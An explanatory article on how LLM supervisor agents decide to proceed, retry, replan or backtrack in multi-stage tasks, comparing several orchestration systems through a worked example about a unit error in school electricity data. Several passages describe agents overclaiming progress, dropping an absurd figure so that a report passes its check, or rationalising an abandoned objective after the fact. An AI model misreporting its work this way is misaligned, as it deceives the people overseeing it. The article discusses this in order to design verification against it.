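# How LLM supervisor agents decide to proceed, retry or backtrack in multi-stage tasks

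## What a supervisor agent does

A supervisor agent is a large language model (LLM) that directs other LLM agents through a long task. It assigns each agent part of the work, checks the result, and decides whether to proceed, retry that part, change the plan, return to earlier work that seemed finished, or stop. Developers build such systems for software, data analysis and scientific research, where a job can run for hours and an early mistake may go unnoticed until near the end.

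### The agent loop and its limits

An agent, in the sense engineers now give the word, is a language model running in a loop. The model reads some text and chooses an action, such as a web search or a command. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model reads again. The programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval a short definition from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop its familiar form by having a model alternate written reasoning with actions. In their notation the agent picks action $a_t$ on the basis of a context

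$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation, meaning a result that came back from outside the model. The context is all that the model has in front of it when it chooses.

The harness is the ordinary code around the model. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* defines it as the loop that calls the model and routes the model's tool calls to the right infrastructure. A model on its own produces only text, so its instruction to go back and clean the data again has no effect until the harness carries it out.

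The context grows with every step, and long tasks often exceed the model's context window, which is the amount it can read at once. The usual remedies discard something, for instance by replacing the early part of the record with a summary. Performance can suffer well before the limit. A second Anthropic post, on harnesses for long-running applications, reports that models tend to lose coherence as the window fills, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began wrapping up work early when it seemed to be near the end of its window. The remedy was to clear the context and start a fresh agent with a written handoff.

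The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that early wrong decisions accumulate in a single unbroken sequence of steps. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that such an error spreads through both the agent's context and the files it works on. An agent that notices the error late can append corrections, but the bad reasoning is still in its context and some of the damage to the files may be hard to reverse.

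How soon these problems appear depends on the model. The same Anthropic post describes Claude Opus 4.6 working coherently for over two hours to build a browser-based music program. The work didn't have to be divided into small chunks, as it did with the previous version. Length alone is therefore a weaker reason to split up a task than it used to be.

### Supervisor and workers

Multi-agent systems commonly split a task using a hub-and-spoke design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a single central agent that holds the overall state, breaks the task into parts and combines the workers' results. It chooses a suitable worker for each part, gives that worker the relevant information, and detects when a worker has failed. All communication passes through it. Papers also call this supervisor an orchestrator, manager or lead.

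Each worker normally has its own context. In *Mozi* (2026), a drug discovery system, every worker has a separate context window and, in production, a tool list restricted by role, so a worker assigned to research cannot start resource-intensive molecular simulations. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes LATTE, a system that restricts context further. Each worker reads only the descriptions of its own subtask and the subtasks directly before it. The lead reads the task graph and the workers' messages, but not the full record of what they did.

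This keeps every context short, but the supervisor has to judge work it did not see being done. A worker may report that it merged forty files and found no missing values. If it made an assumption it did not report, the supervisor will learn of it only by opening the result or running a check that happens to catch it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 systems, describes the general trade-off similarly: decomposition makes each part simpler but adds the work of coordinating and reassembling the parts.

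Many of these systems divide a task into stages. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a stage as having distinct responsibilities, conditions for advancement and an output that a later stage or participant relies on. When this output is stored, for example as a table, a test log or a draft, it is called an artifact. A gate is the check between one stage and the next, and the verifier is whatever performs the check, which can be a test, a program or another model.

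### A unit error in a four-stage analysis

Suppose a city wants to know how much electricity its forty schools use and why some use more than others. A supervisor divides the job into four stages. One worker collects a year of meter files, a second cleans them into a single table, a third models how consumption depends on floor area and heating, and a fourth writes the report.

Thirty of the files are in kilowatt-hours and ten are in watt-hours, but the cleaning worker reads them all as kilowatt-hours. If each school uses about 200,000 kilowatt-hours a year, ten of them now appear to use 200 million. The table has no gaps and the modelling code runs, so the work passes both gates. The draft report then puts average annual consumption at about 50 million kilowatt-hours per school, some 250 times the true figure.

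Say that collecting took three hours of agent work, cleaning one, modelling two and reporting one. The supervisor, looking at the draft, has these moves:

| Move | What it means | What happens to the error | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Accept the stage and go on, or finish | The city receives the absurd figure | None |
| Retry | Run the same stage again from the same inputs, with or without feedback | The report changes its wording and keeps its bad data | 1 hour |
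| Replan | Change the remaining steps without reopening a finished stage, here by adding an outlier check before the report | The average may come right, but the model still rests on the bad table | 2 hours, if the check takes one |
| Backtrack to modelling | Reopen the modelling stage and redo what follows | A new model fits the same bad table | 3 hours |
| Backtrack to cleaning | Reopen the cleaning stage and redo what follows | The correction reaches the table, the model and the report | 4 hours |
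| Restart | Begin the whole task again, with or without notes from the failed attempt | The error goes only if the new cleaning worker handles units correctly | 7 hours |
| Stop or ask a person | Halt, or show someone the figure and the suspect files | The outcome depends on the answer | A person's time, then probably 4 hours |

Retrying makes sense when the fault is inside the stage itself, such as a crashed tool or an incomplete output. The supervisor in *AstroGenesis* (2026), an astrophysics system, responds to such failures by repeating the request with changed parameters, sending it to a different agent or asking the user to clarify. In the schools report, a retry could do harm, because a worker told that the average looks absurd may simply leave it out, which would remove the only visible symptom without fixing the model.

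Replanning helps when the remaining steps in a plan are wrong. *Mozi*'s supervisor replans when a step fails or yields too little information. In this case the problem is in an earlier step, and any step added after modelling can only compensate for it.

Backtracking to cleaning is the fastest of the listed options that repair everything, but it depends on the supervisor picking the right stage. Reopening modelling instead takes three hours and leaves the main problem in place. *EasyFoam* (2026), in which agents work on simulations with the fluid-dynamics software OpenFOAM, has an explicit procedure for backtracking. Its stages are plan, write, run and postprocess. When a check fails, the system looks for the earliest stage that the failure implicates, and the specialist for that stage makes the repair. The system then marks the affected artifacts, and everything that depends on them, as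 invalid, and reassesses the reopened stage and the affected later work. For the schools, this would invalidate the cleaned data table, the model and the report but keep the raw meter files, which saves three hours compared with a restart.

*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes a similar manager for scientific projects. The manager deletes the invalidated intermediate artifacts and re-enters the earlier stage with a structured critique, so the second cleaning worker would know what to look for. It also limits the number of loops. A project that reaches the limit is labeled "blocked", even if its tasks are nominally complete.

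Sometimes no automatic step can resolve a problem. If the ten files have no unit labels and the supplier's documentation is missing, rerunning the cleaning stage only produces another guess, so it makes sense to ask the supplier.

Going back also takes longer the later an error is found. A gate after cleaning that checked each school against a plausible range would have caught the mistake, and fixing it would have taken a one-hour retry. The same mistake takes four hours to fix when it is found two stages later, in the draft report. The chance that at least one stage has gone wrong also rises with the number of stages.

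### Backtracking is a decision, restoring is an operation

A supervisor backtracks when it decides to reopen an earlier stage. Restoring means returning to a checkpoint, a saved state from which work can continue. Either can happen without the other. For example, the supervisor may reopen the cleaning stage and tell a worker to correct the conversion in the existing table, without restoring anything. Or a worker halfway through cleaning may spoil its table and restore the copy from ten minutes before. This doesn't reopen any finished stage.

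The harness can restore the workspace, meaning the files and running programs, and can separately restore the agent's context. If it restores only the workspace, the bad table disappears but the context still contains a record of what went wrong. Restoring the context as well removes that record, unless the harness inserts a note about the failed attempt.

Papers use the word "rollback" for all of this:

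- In *Argus* (2026), a system for long research projects, a rollback is a decision about stages. A manager agent sends the project back to an earlier stage, and the record of attempted routes, measurements and verdicts stays in place. Six paper-writing projects went through 16 such rollbacks and all reached completed submissions. There was no matching set of projects without rollbacks, so the count shows that agents use the move and leaves open how much it helps.
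- In *Planarian* (2026), a rollback restores the environment, including local files, running processes and the state of remote services. It leaves the agent's context alone.
- Zhuang and colleagues restore the context and the workspace directory together, to the same step, and then add a summary of the abandoned attempt. They call this a rewind and discuss it as a form of rollback. It cannot undo anything outside the directory, such as a request already sent over the network.

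*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes three different operations: reverting a stored fact or decision, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect already committed in the world, such as a payment.

The difference matters in practice because a faithful restoration can bring back bad work. In the schools example, a checkpoint from the end of the cleaning stage is complete and readable but useless, because it contains the wrong table. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent saves an approved version A of a document, then an exploratory version B that fails a required check. A tool call then fails, and a rule that restores the newest checkpoint would bring back B. If the agent then repairs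 B and finishes with a valid document, the final result will not show that the wrong version was restored.

After choosing a saved state, the supervisor still has to decide what to do from there. If the failed call may already have changed something outside the system, repeating it could make the change twice. Zhang and Liu therefore treat the saved state and the action taken from it as separate choices that need permission as a pair. They also count a justified refusal to continue as a correct decision.

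### Fixed pipelines and supervisors that can turn back

In the simplest multi-stage systems, designers set the order of stages in advance and each output goes to the next stage, so no supervisor has to decide whether to proceed, retry or backtrack. Two early examples imitated a software company. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) uses five roles in sequence, from product manager to quality tester, and the engineer can debug failing code up to three times without leaving the coding step. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses phases for design, coding and testing, and passes forward only the solution from each phase because the full conversation would not fit in the context.

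Fixed pipelines are still in use. *QuantumNovelty* (2026), which reviews papers and patents in quantum science, records "proceed" when a stage's program exits without an error code and "fail" otherwise. A human operator then decides whether to rerun, resume or abandon. A cleaning program that misreads watt-hours exits without an error code, so the pipeline would record "proceed" despite the mistake.

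At the other extreme, every worker returns to the supervisor, which may call any worker next. Wang and colleagues distinguish workflow control, with predefined stages and transitions, from autonomous control, in which an agent selects its next actions from the current state. They note that designers can combine the two. *EasyFoam* and *Argus* combine them by having named stages in a set order and letting the system go back.

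Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much it helps to let agents change the plan during a run. They ran 300 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on three tasks, comparing five ways to organise a team of five agents. In one, called LATTE, workers propose new subtasks during the run and a lead maintains a graph of the dependencies between subtasks. Another used the same kind of graph but froze it after planning. The figures below are for accuracy.

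| Task | LATTE | Frozen plan | Leader and workers | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 96% | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| Debugging | 100% | 44% | 90% | 32% |
| Extending a code library | 40% | 40% | 23% | 6% |

On data analysis, LATTE also used about 122,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per successful run, compared with about 400,000 for the frozen plan. In the last row, where the library's required functions were known from the start, the frozen plan matched LATTE's accuracy and beat an ordinary leader with four workers. Flexibility helped where the work itself revealed what needed doing. The experiment tests the whole coordination scheme, including the lead's ability to reassign stalled work and order extra checks. It does not isolate the effect of backtracking, because no two conditions differ only in whether the lead may reopen finished work.

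In a study closer to the schools example, Jia and colleagues (2026) injected many types of fault into several multi-agent systems. They found that designs with feedback loops neutralised a large share of the faults that make linear workflows collapse, and credited a shared pool of messages from which later agents can retrieve information. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), which recounts the result, objects that they never tested this explanation. If the explanation is right, letting the report writer look at the original meter files provides some of the protection, even if no one reopens the cleaning stage.

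## How supervisors choose the next step

The harness in the schools example could carry out any of the listed moves, but something has to choose which one. Published systems leave this choice to a language model following a prompt, rules fixed in the harness's code, or a language model trained to direct others. They also differ in what the supervisor sees, who judges the work, which moves the supervisor may make and what ends the run. A published design shows that such a supervisor has been built, but it is weaker evidence that any one part helps, because most tests compare whole systems.

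### Magentic-One's two loops

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal et al., 2024) describes a general-purpose system from Microsoft Research that is old for the field but still a clear example of a supervisor run by a prompted model. An orchestrator directs four workers, which browse the web, read files, write code and run code. The orchestrator works in two nested loops.

The outer loop starts when a request arrives. The orchestrator writes a task ledger, a note that separates facts it has been given or has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Keeping the guesses apart lets the model use something it half remembers without treating it as established. The orchestrator then reads a description of each worker and adds a plan in ordinary language that assigns an agent to each step. The plan is a hint that no agent has to follow exactly.

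The inner loop then begins. Before each assignment the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

- Has the team fully met the request?
- Is the team going round in circles?
- Is it getting anywhere?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent be told or asked?

If the team is looping or has stopped making progress, the harness adds one to a stall counter. In Microsoft's diagram of the process, the orchestrator returns to the outer loop when the count exceeds two. Until then, it gives the next instruction, which gives the team a chance to recover from a failed search or a page that would not load. In the outer loop, the orchestrator considers what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently, then updates the task ledger and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and reset their states, and the inner loop starts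 again.

The run ends when the orchestrator decides the task is complete, or when it reaches a limit on attempts or time. The orchestrator then reviews the whole transcript and gives a final answer or its best guess.

The outer loop replans and partly restarts the task, since the workers start afresh but the ledger carries over. The orchestrator can backtrack by telling any worker to redo anything, but the design has no separate backtracking move and doesn't track which later results depended on the work being redone. Code increments the stall counter, but the model decides what counts as a stall, so an orchestrator that mistakes activity for progress will never reach the limit.

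Magentic-One completed 38% of tasks on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and file reading, and 32.8% on WebArena, which uses simulated websites. These scores were statistically comparable to those of the best systems of the time. Fourney and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that each agent added to its performance. None of these experiments tested backtracking.

In the later *Magentic-UI* (2025), the orchestrator still fills in a progress ledger, but a new plan takes effect only if the user approves it.

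### What the supervisor sees

Magentic-One's orchestrator reads its ledger and the team's conversation, which gets very long on long runs. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a crowded context worsens supervision. About two dozen models each directed the same kind of seven-worker team on 679 synthetic tasks with checkable intermediate steps. Models that reasoned at length before each decision often did badly. Lowering GPT-5's reasoning setting cut its token use by about 69% and raised its share of correct steps from 25% to 30%. The paper suggests that the model's own reasoning crowds out the workers' reports. The comparison covers only two model families, both from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

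One remedy is to stop the supervisor from rereading everything. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a controller that keeps a short written account of the run and stores the workers' full outputs in a memory where it can look them up. Each decision goes through four stages. Suppose the workers are writing a mathematical proof and have one lemma left to check:

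1. **Assess.** The controller reads the new outputs and rewrites its account, noting that the main argument looks sound but the lemma is unverified.
2. **Propose.** It lists things it could do next, such as checking the lemma, repairing an earlier attempt or trying another approach. The harness doesn't tell it the remaining budget at this stage, so that it will at least consider expensive ideas.
3. **Evaluate.** It weighs the options against the remaining budget and picks one. This is a judgement in words, with no calculated value behind it.
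4. **Dispatch.** It writes the worker's instruction and chooses which stored outputs the worker will see. A worker making a fresh attempt may see none.

All this deliberation comes out of the same allowance as the work. If the controller uses $c_t$ model calls in a cycle and the workers use $w_t$, the remaining budget is

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t - w_t.$$

Dahal and colleagues compared this four-stage controller with a simpler one that had the same workers and available actions, but chose each action in a single call with the full history as input. They tested both on four benchmarks with three models. The four-stage controller scored 0.4 to 9.2 points higher in all 12 comparisons at the largest budgets. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of that benchmark's hidden tests with the four-stage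 controller and 63.7% with the simpler one.

The extra deliberation could lower scores when fewer calls were allowed. With 400 calls, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% on ProgramBench using the four-stage controller and 62.7% using the simpler one. With 1,200 calls, the four-stage controller scored 1.9 points higher than the simpler one.

Persistence may explain part of the advantage. GPT-5.5 under the simpler controller used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls before stopping, while the four-stage controller used nearly all of its budget. But the simpler controller with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as the budget grew and gained only 2.6 points, so extra work alone does not explain the difference. The experiment changed the short account, the four stages and the access to memory at once, so its results don't show which of them matters. A weakness of the short account is that the controller may leave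 out a detail that later becomes important, and will then recover it only if it looks for it.

Timing is a separate problem. A supervisor that reads only finished reports may learn of an obstacle long after the worker met it. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, put a simple bound on this. Suppose a worker needs at least $H_{\min}$ uninterrupted steps to work coherently, a problem is equally likely to appear at any point in its run, and help is useful only within $\delta$ steps. If the supervisor can act only when the worker finishes, the chance that help comes in time is at most

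$$\min\left\{1, \frac{\delta}{H_{\min}}\right\}.$$

With a 40-step assignment and a 5-step window, that is one in eight.

The POrchestra system lets a worker pause at any point and ask for a different goal, more information, other tools or a larger budget. The worker describes its progress and what is blocking it, and includes the tool outputs that support its request. The orchestrator then either revises the assignment or stops the worker. After a revision, the worker continues with its context intact and the change recorded in it.

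Feng and colleagues tested POrchestra with three worker models on three benchmarks. POrchestra beat the strongest competing system in all nine comparisons, by about 4.6 percentage points on average. The gains were largest, 7 to 11 points, on GAIA2, where circumstances change during the task, but were one point with each model on a set of software repairs. The orchestrator in these comparisons was a prompted Gemini 3 Flash, so the gains came from the system's design, not from the training method described below.

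They also compared workers' requests with other ways of deciding when to call the orchestrator. In one test, they took tools away mid-task, and workers that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. On GAIA2, having the orchestrator check in more often helped with tasks whose requirements changed but could lower overall success, apparently by disrupting the work. Calling it only when a worker finished or hit an error missed problems that produced no error. These comparisons test fairly directly when a supervisor should step in, but they don't test reopening a finished stage.

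### Who judges the work

A worker's confidence in its own output can be a very poor guide to whether that output is correct. In Dahal and colleagues' proof-writing test, Gemini 3.1 Pro workers' ratings of their own answers ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The controller's verdicts, produced by the same model, did so 88% of the time. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

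*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) separates the roles further. Its orchestrator never attempts the problem and has only three actions. *Discover* sends a new worker to solve the whole problem by a stated approach. *Compare* gives one worker several existing solutions and asks for a better one. *Accept* calls a verifier, which is told to assume that the chosen solution is wrong and look for the reason. If the verifier finds none, the run ends. If it disputes the solution, it must supply its own, which joins the other candidates.

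The verifier receives the problem and the proposed answer without the reasoning behind it, so that reasoning cannot influence its verdict. This also limits the value of its objections. The orchestrator's prompt ranks a comparison of answers above a verifier's objection, because the comparing worker has read the reasoning behind each answer. It ranks both above the number of solutions that agree.

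Meng and Zhang tested ODSA with three models on 50 expert-written questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 50 programming problems. Compared with a single direct answer, ODSA raised accuracy by 4.7 to 18.0 points on the exam questions and by 0.6 to 14.0 points on the programming problems, at 9 to 22 times the cost. A fairer baseline spends the same money on generating several solutions and merging them with one further call. This gained 7.4 points on average, compared with 9.0 for ODSA, so most of the benefit doesn't need an orchestrator.

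The verifier's contribution is unclear. Removing it lowered accuracy by 4.0 points with one model and 3.3 with another but raised it by 3.3 with the third, and most such differences were within the variation between repeated runs. ODSA also never divides the task into stages, so it has no earlier stage to reopen, and its results concern choosing among complete attempts.

Another option is to rely on language models' judgement as little as possible. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, keeps a ledger of every task's identifier, description, owner and status, and a program checks that the entries are complete and consistent. This is meant to stop agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made. But an entry can pass these checks and still be false, for example if an agent wrongly marks a lemma "done".

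*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps two records of progress. The worker writes a *claimed state*, which describes what it reports having done. The orchestrator, here an ordinary program, keeps an *authoritative state* that the worker cannot write to. Between the two, a validator inspects the files on disk instead of relying on the worker's report. It can check the value of a field, count the files in a folder, or confirm that the process is in a permitted state or that the worker used only permitted tools. The framework also tests these checks by deliberately damaging sample files, which exposes any check that always passes.

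The trial was a security audit with one hidden flaw that let an attacker bypass authentication. A competing workflow also had gates, but relied on the agent's own report within each stage. It produced 25,232 files of recovered source code, examined 19 of them and missed the flaw. StateGate's agent produced 178 files, examined them all and found it. Because this was a single task, the result illustrates a failure that file-based checks can prevent, but not how often they prevent it.

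Huang and colleagues also argue that such checks, unlike written instructions, don't weaken as the context grows. If $m$ steps each need a check and each check fails with probability $\delta$, the chance that all of them hold is $(1-\delta)^m$, regardless of context length. Ten checks with a 1% failure rate would all hold about 90% of the time. The formula covers only requirements that someone has turned into checks, and a check may be incomplete. Counting files, for example, shows that they exist but not that their contents are right.

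Software repair allows a more meaningful test, because an agent can run a script that tries to reproduce the reported fault. PMCoder, an agent described in *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), reruns such a script after its edits. In a small sample, the script passed in 18 of 20 runs that ended in a correct repair and in 5 of 18 that did not. A pass is therefore a useful sign of progress, but a supervisor relying on it alone would have wrongly approved more than a quarter of the failed runs.

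### Which moves the supervisor may make

A supervisor can handle visible errors well and still fail most of its tasks. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the model Kimi-K2 scored 95 out of 100 for detecting and recovering from workers' errors but completed only 10% of tasks. The researchers also traced failures in four existing types of multi-agent system, and attributed 32.4% of them to the workers and most of the rest to the orchestrator. Some designers have responded by giving the supervisor fewer choices.

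StateGate has the fewest options for the next step. Its main loop gives a worker the instructions and tools for the current stage only, runs the worker, and calls the validator. If the work passes, the program records the new authoritative state and moves on. If it fails, the program adds a list of what is missing to the worker's instructions and runs the stage again, up to a fixed number of times. This is a retry with feedback, though Huang and colleagues call it a rollback. The program never returns to a stage that has passed, and when it resumes an interrupted run, it skips the gates already passed.

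PMCoder's backtracking rule is written in code. A model call first divides the repair into sub-tasks. A program then tracks whether the agent is exploring, forming a hypothesis, editing or verifying, based on the agent's commands and stated reasoning. The program accepts a move forward at once but waits for repeated evidence before accepting a move back, because the agent may look at an old file once without returning to an earlier stage.

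After the first 10 steps, any of these signs can lead the program to conclude that the agent is stuck:

| Sign | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Commands that keep returning errors | 5 |
| Edits to the same file | 6 |
| File reads without any edit | 15 |
| Repeats of the same action | 8 |

The program then marks the current sub-task as failed and adds recovery sub-tasks. One template has the agent restore the edited files to their last committed version and attempt the repair again. The program must wait eight steps before triggering another backtrack, so that a long run does not fill up with new plans. The program only advises the agent, by adding text to the result of the agent's latest command, and cannot block an action or revert a file itself.

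In one run, the agent correctly diagnosed a fault in the web framework Django but then damaged the file it needed to fix. In its next message, PMCoder told the agent to restore the file and repeated the agent's diagnosis, and the agent made the right repair. The baseline agent reached the same diagnosis but edited the wrong file.

On 500 software issues, using a fairly small model (Qwen3-Coder-30B), PMCoder resolved an average of 167.3 over three runs, compared with 142.3 for the same agent without its planner and memory. That is a gain of 25 issues, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.3 to 35.7. The planner alone added 6.3, and the memory, which retrieves earlier observations, added 8.3 alone, so the combined gain was about 10 issues more than the sum of their separate gains. PMCoder also repeated failed commands half as often and returned to clean files 46% more often. Zhang and colleagues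 did not test the planner with only its backtracking removed, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from backtracking. The results do suggest that an instruction to go back is more useful to an agent that can also recall what it had learned.

The table puts these systems in terms of the moves from the schools example.

| System | Do the current work again | Change the remaining plan | Reopen earlier work |
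|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Yes, by a new instruction | Yes, once the stall count passes two | Only as an ordinary instruction |
| Four-stage controller | Yes, as a repair or a fresh attempt | It chooses new work every cycle | A worker can start from any stored output |
| ODSA | Yes, by a new approach | There is no plan, because the task stays whole | It can compare or accept older solutions |
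| StateGate | Yes, up to a limit | No | No |
| PMCoder | The agent decides | Adds recovery sub-tasks | Recommends it after signs of trouble |
| POrchestra | Yes, with a new worker | Can revise an assignment in progress | Only by assigning the work again |

None of them has what EasyFoam and Argus have, a named move that sends the whole project back to an earlier stage.

### What ends the run

A supervisor that can always do more work needs a reason to stop. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, make stopping one of five actions that compete on a common score. The others are answering, retrieving a document, calling a tool and verifying. In state $s_t$, each action $a$ scores

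$$U(a \mid s_t) = \text{Gain} - \lambda_1\,\text{StepCost} - \lambda_2\,\text{Uncertainty} - \lambda_3\,\text{Redundancy},$$

and the controller takes the action with the highest score. The language model estimates the expected gain and the uncertainty itself, and the operator sets the weights $\lambda$.

The formula shows why a run continued or stopped, but it did not improve the decisions. On 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, an ordinary ReAct agent scored 0.266 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer and used about 547 tokens per question, while the formula's controller scored 0.236 and used about 1,294. Poor estimates were part of the problem, since expected gain had a correlation of only 0.15 with the final score and uncertainty had almost none. Penalising actions that repeated an earlier one in different words reduced the controller's token use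 by 10.6% for about the same score. Questions this short leave little room for a supervisor's benefits to outweigh the extra tokens it uses, so the result may not carry over to tasks lasting hours.

Other designs set limits on the model's judgement. ODSA gives the orchestrator 20 worker calls and five chances to accept an answer. Each time the verifier disputes an answer, the orchestrator gets all 20 calls back, since the question is evidently still open. The fifth acceptance is final and unchecked, so that a verifier that objects to everything can't prolong the run forever.

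The four-stage controller can stop at any point and submit any stored answer, including an early one that later revisions made worse. On the reasoning benchmarks, its instructions strongly favour continuing, because workers tend to rate answers highly even when they contain a subtle error. Continuing can also make results worse. On a set of chess problems, the controller did worse than its simpler alternative, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested that further checking had cast doubt on correct answers.

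The systems also differ in what they return when they run out of attempts. Magentic-One returns its best guess, ODSA returns its last accepted solution, and StateGate stops and produces a report that names the failed gate. Guessing usually helps on a benchmark, since a blank answer scores nothing, but the city in the schools example would be better off with the failure report.

### Training a supervisor

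A prompted supervisor relies on a general-purpose model's existing judgement about delegation. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) instead trains a model as the orchestrator and leaves the workers unchanged. The orchestrator proposes a milestone, which is an intermediate goal that can be checked separately. It then plans the sub-tasks and their dependencies and assigns workers, with independent sub-tasks running in parallel. After receiving the results, it sets another milestone or gives the final answer.

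The difficulty in training is to know which decision deserves the credit when a run succeeds. E3-Orch keeps the history up to a chosen decision, generates alternatives to that decision, and plays each one out to the end. Because the alternatives share the same past, a difference in how they turn out says more about the decision itself. Each decision then earns three rewards:

- The performance reward depends on how many of the runs that followed reached a correct answer.
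- The cost reward is higher when those runs cost less than the alternatives.
- The completeness reward is 1 if the milestone or plan is well formed and can run, and 0 otherwise.

The performance reward allows for small samples. If $k$ of the $n$ runs after a decision succeeded, it is

$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\; 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\; n-k+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one with no successes in the same number of runs. One success in one run earns 0.83, while two in four earn 0.92, because the larger sample is stronger evidence that the decision can work. A simple average would have ranked them the other way round.

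E3-Orch scored highest on all seven benchmarks with both sets of workers, beating the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 points, and had 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token. Training without the shared histories lowered scores by about 4 points. Leaving out the cost reward had less effect on accuracy but raised token use by 24% to 82%. None of the three rewards specifically targets reopening earlier work, so if the model learned to do this, it was because it led to more correct answers or to runs that used fewer tokens.

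Feng and colleagues get a more detailed training signal from POrchestra's workers. When a worker asks for a change, a model judges whether the request reveals a mistake in the orchestrator's earlier assignment, such as an unclear goal, or has another cause, such as a user changing the requirements halfway through. If the orchestrator made a mistake, the model writes a short piece of advice. Training then pushes the orchestrator towards the decision it would have made with that advice, and also rewards it for successful runs.

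Training with advice and a reward for success improved Qwen3.5-9B, a small orchestrator that had already learned from expert examples. Its success rate rose from 72.4% to 77.9% on GAIA and from 43.8% to 49.2% on GAIA2. Removing either the advice or the reward reduced these gains by roughly 2 to 3 points.

### The schools analysis under three supervisors

The watt-hour error causes no crash, no missing file and no repeated action, so it is a hard case for any of these designs.

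Magentic-One's orchestrator might start by noting in its task ledger an educated guess that a school uses about 200,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The workers then collect, clean and model the data. After each step the orchestrator checks whether the team is making progress. It is, so the stall counter stays at zero. The draft then arrives with an average of 50 million. If the orchestrator compares this figure with its guess, it can send a worker back to the meter files. If it attributes the error to the report writer, it may order several useless rewrites before the counter forces a new plan. A prompted supervisor like this one can respond to a fault that nobody anticipated, but nothing requires it to look for one, and it is likely to miss errors when the report sounds confident and the work is progressing steadily.

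StateGate's validator would check the cleaned table directly. If its rule for the cleaning stage required forty schools and no missing values, the table would pass, the program would record the stage as complete, and no later discovery could reopen it. If the only plausibility check were on the final report, the program would rerun the report writer until its retries ran out, then stop. That would keep the absurd figure from reaching the city, but a rewrite that omitted the figure could pass the check. The plausible-range check suggested earlier would have prevented this, but supervisors fixed in code miss whatever their developers did not think to check. PMCoder's signs of trouble would not help either, since the cleaning worker finishes without a failed command.

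Under POrchestra, the best chance to catch the unit error comes during cleaning. If the worker notices that ten schools appear to use about a thousand times as much electricity as the others, it can pause, send the orchestrator a sample of the readings and ask for the supplier's documentation. The orchestrator provides it, and the worker corrects the units before anyone uses the data to build a model. But if the worker doesn't notice the pattern, it won't ask, and the orchestrator has no reason to intervene because it sees only what the worker sends.

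Training would make that orchestrator better at acting on such a request but would not make the request more likely. Training a supervisor on this kind of work would also be hard, because the methods used for E3-Orch and POrchestra need tasks whose final results can be scored, and nobody has a verified figure for how much electricity the city's schools use.

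## A stage-based supervisor in detail

The manager agent in Argus can send a whole project back to any earlier stage, which those three supervisors cannot do. Researchers from Microsoft, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions built Argus for projects that last for days, such as writing a research paper, and published a technical report on it in August 2026.

*Argus* lets agents change their objective during a task, but requires evidence for the change, a decision by someone with the authority to make it, and a record of both. These requirements are needed because a system that abandons its target may have discovered that the target was wrong, or it may have failed and justified the change afterwards, and the finished work can look the same either way. Most designers avoid this problem by fixing the objective in advance.

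The report writes a project's terms at time $t$ as

$$K_t = (\iota, o_t, c_t, v_t),$$

where $\iota$ is what the user ultimately wants, $o_t$ is the current objective, $c_t$ is the set of known constraints and $v_t$ is the set of criteria for checking the work. For the schools, the user wants to know why some use more electricity than others, and the current objective might be a model based on floor area and heating. If the heating records turn out to be missing, the objective can change but the user's question has to stay the same. No single function in the code enforces this. The formula summarises permissions and records in several parts of the system, so it describes what the team intend better than it describes a guarantee.

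### Four agents with different authority

Argus divides the supervisor's job among three agents and gives the hands-on work to a fourth. All four are language models.

| Role | What it decides | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The objective, the overall route and the current stage | An order to hold, advance or go back |
| Planner | The next task and the evidence it must produce | A task small enough for one mission |
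| Engineer | How to carry out the task | Files, measurements and a handoff |
| Reviewer | Whether the result is done, needs more work or is blocked | A verdict and the next action |

Only the Manager can change the stage. The Planner can propose work but cannot declare it complete, and the Reviewer can reject a result but cannot rewrite the task that led to it.

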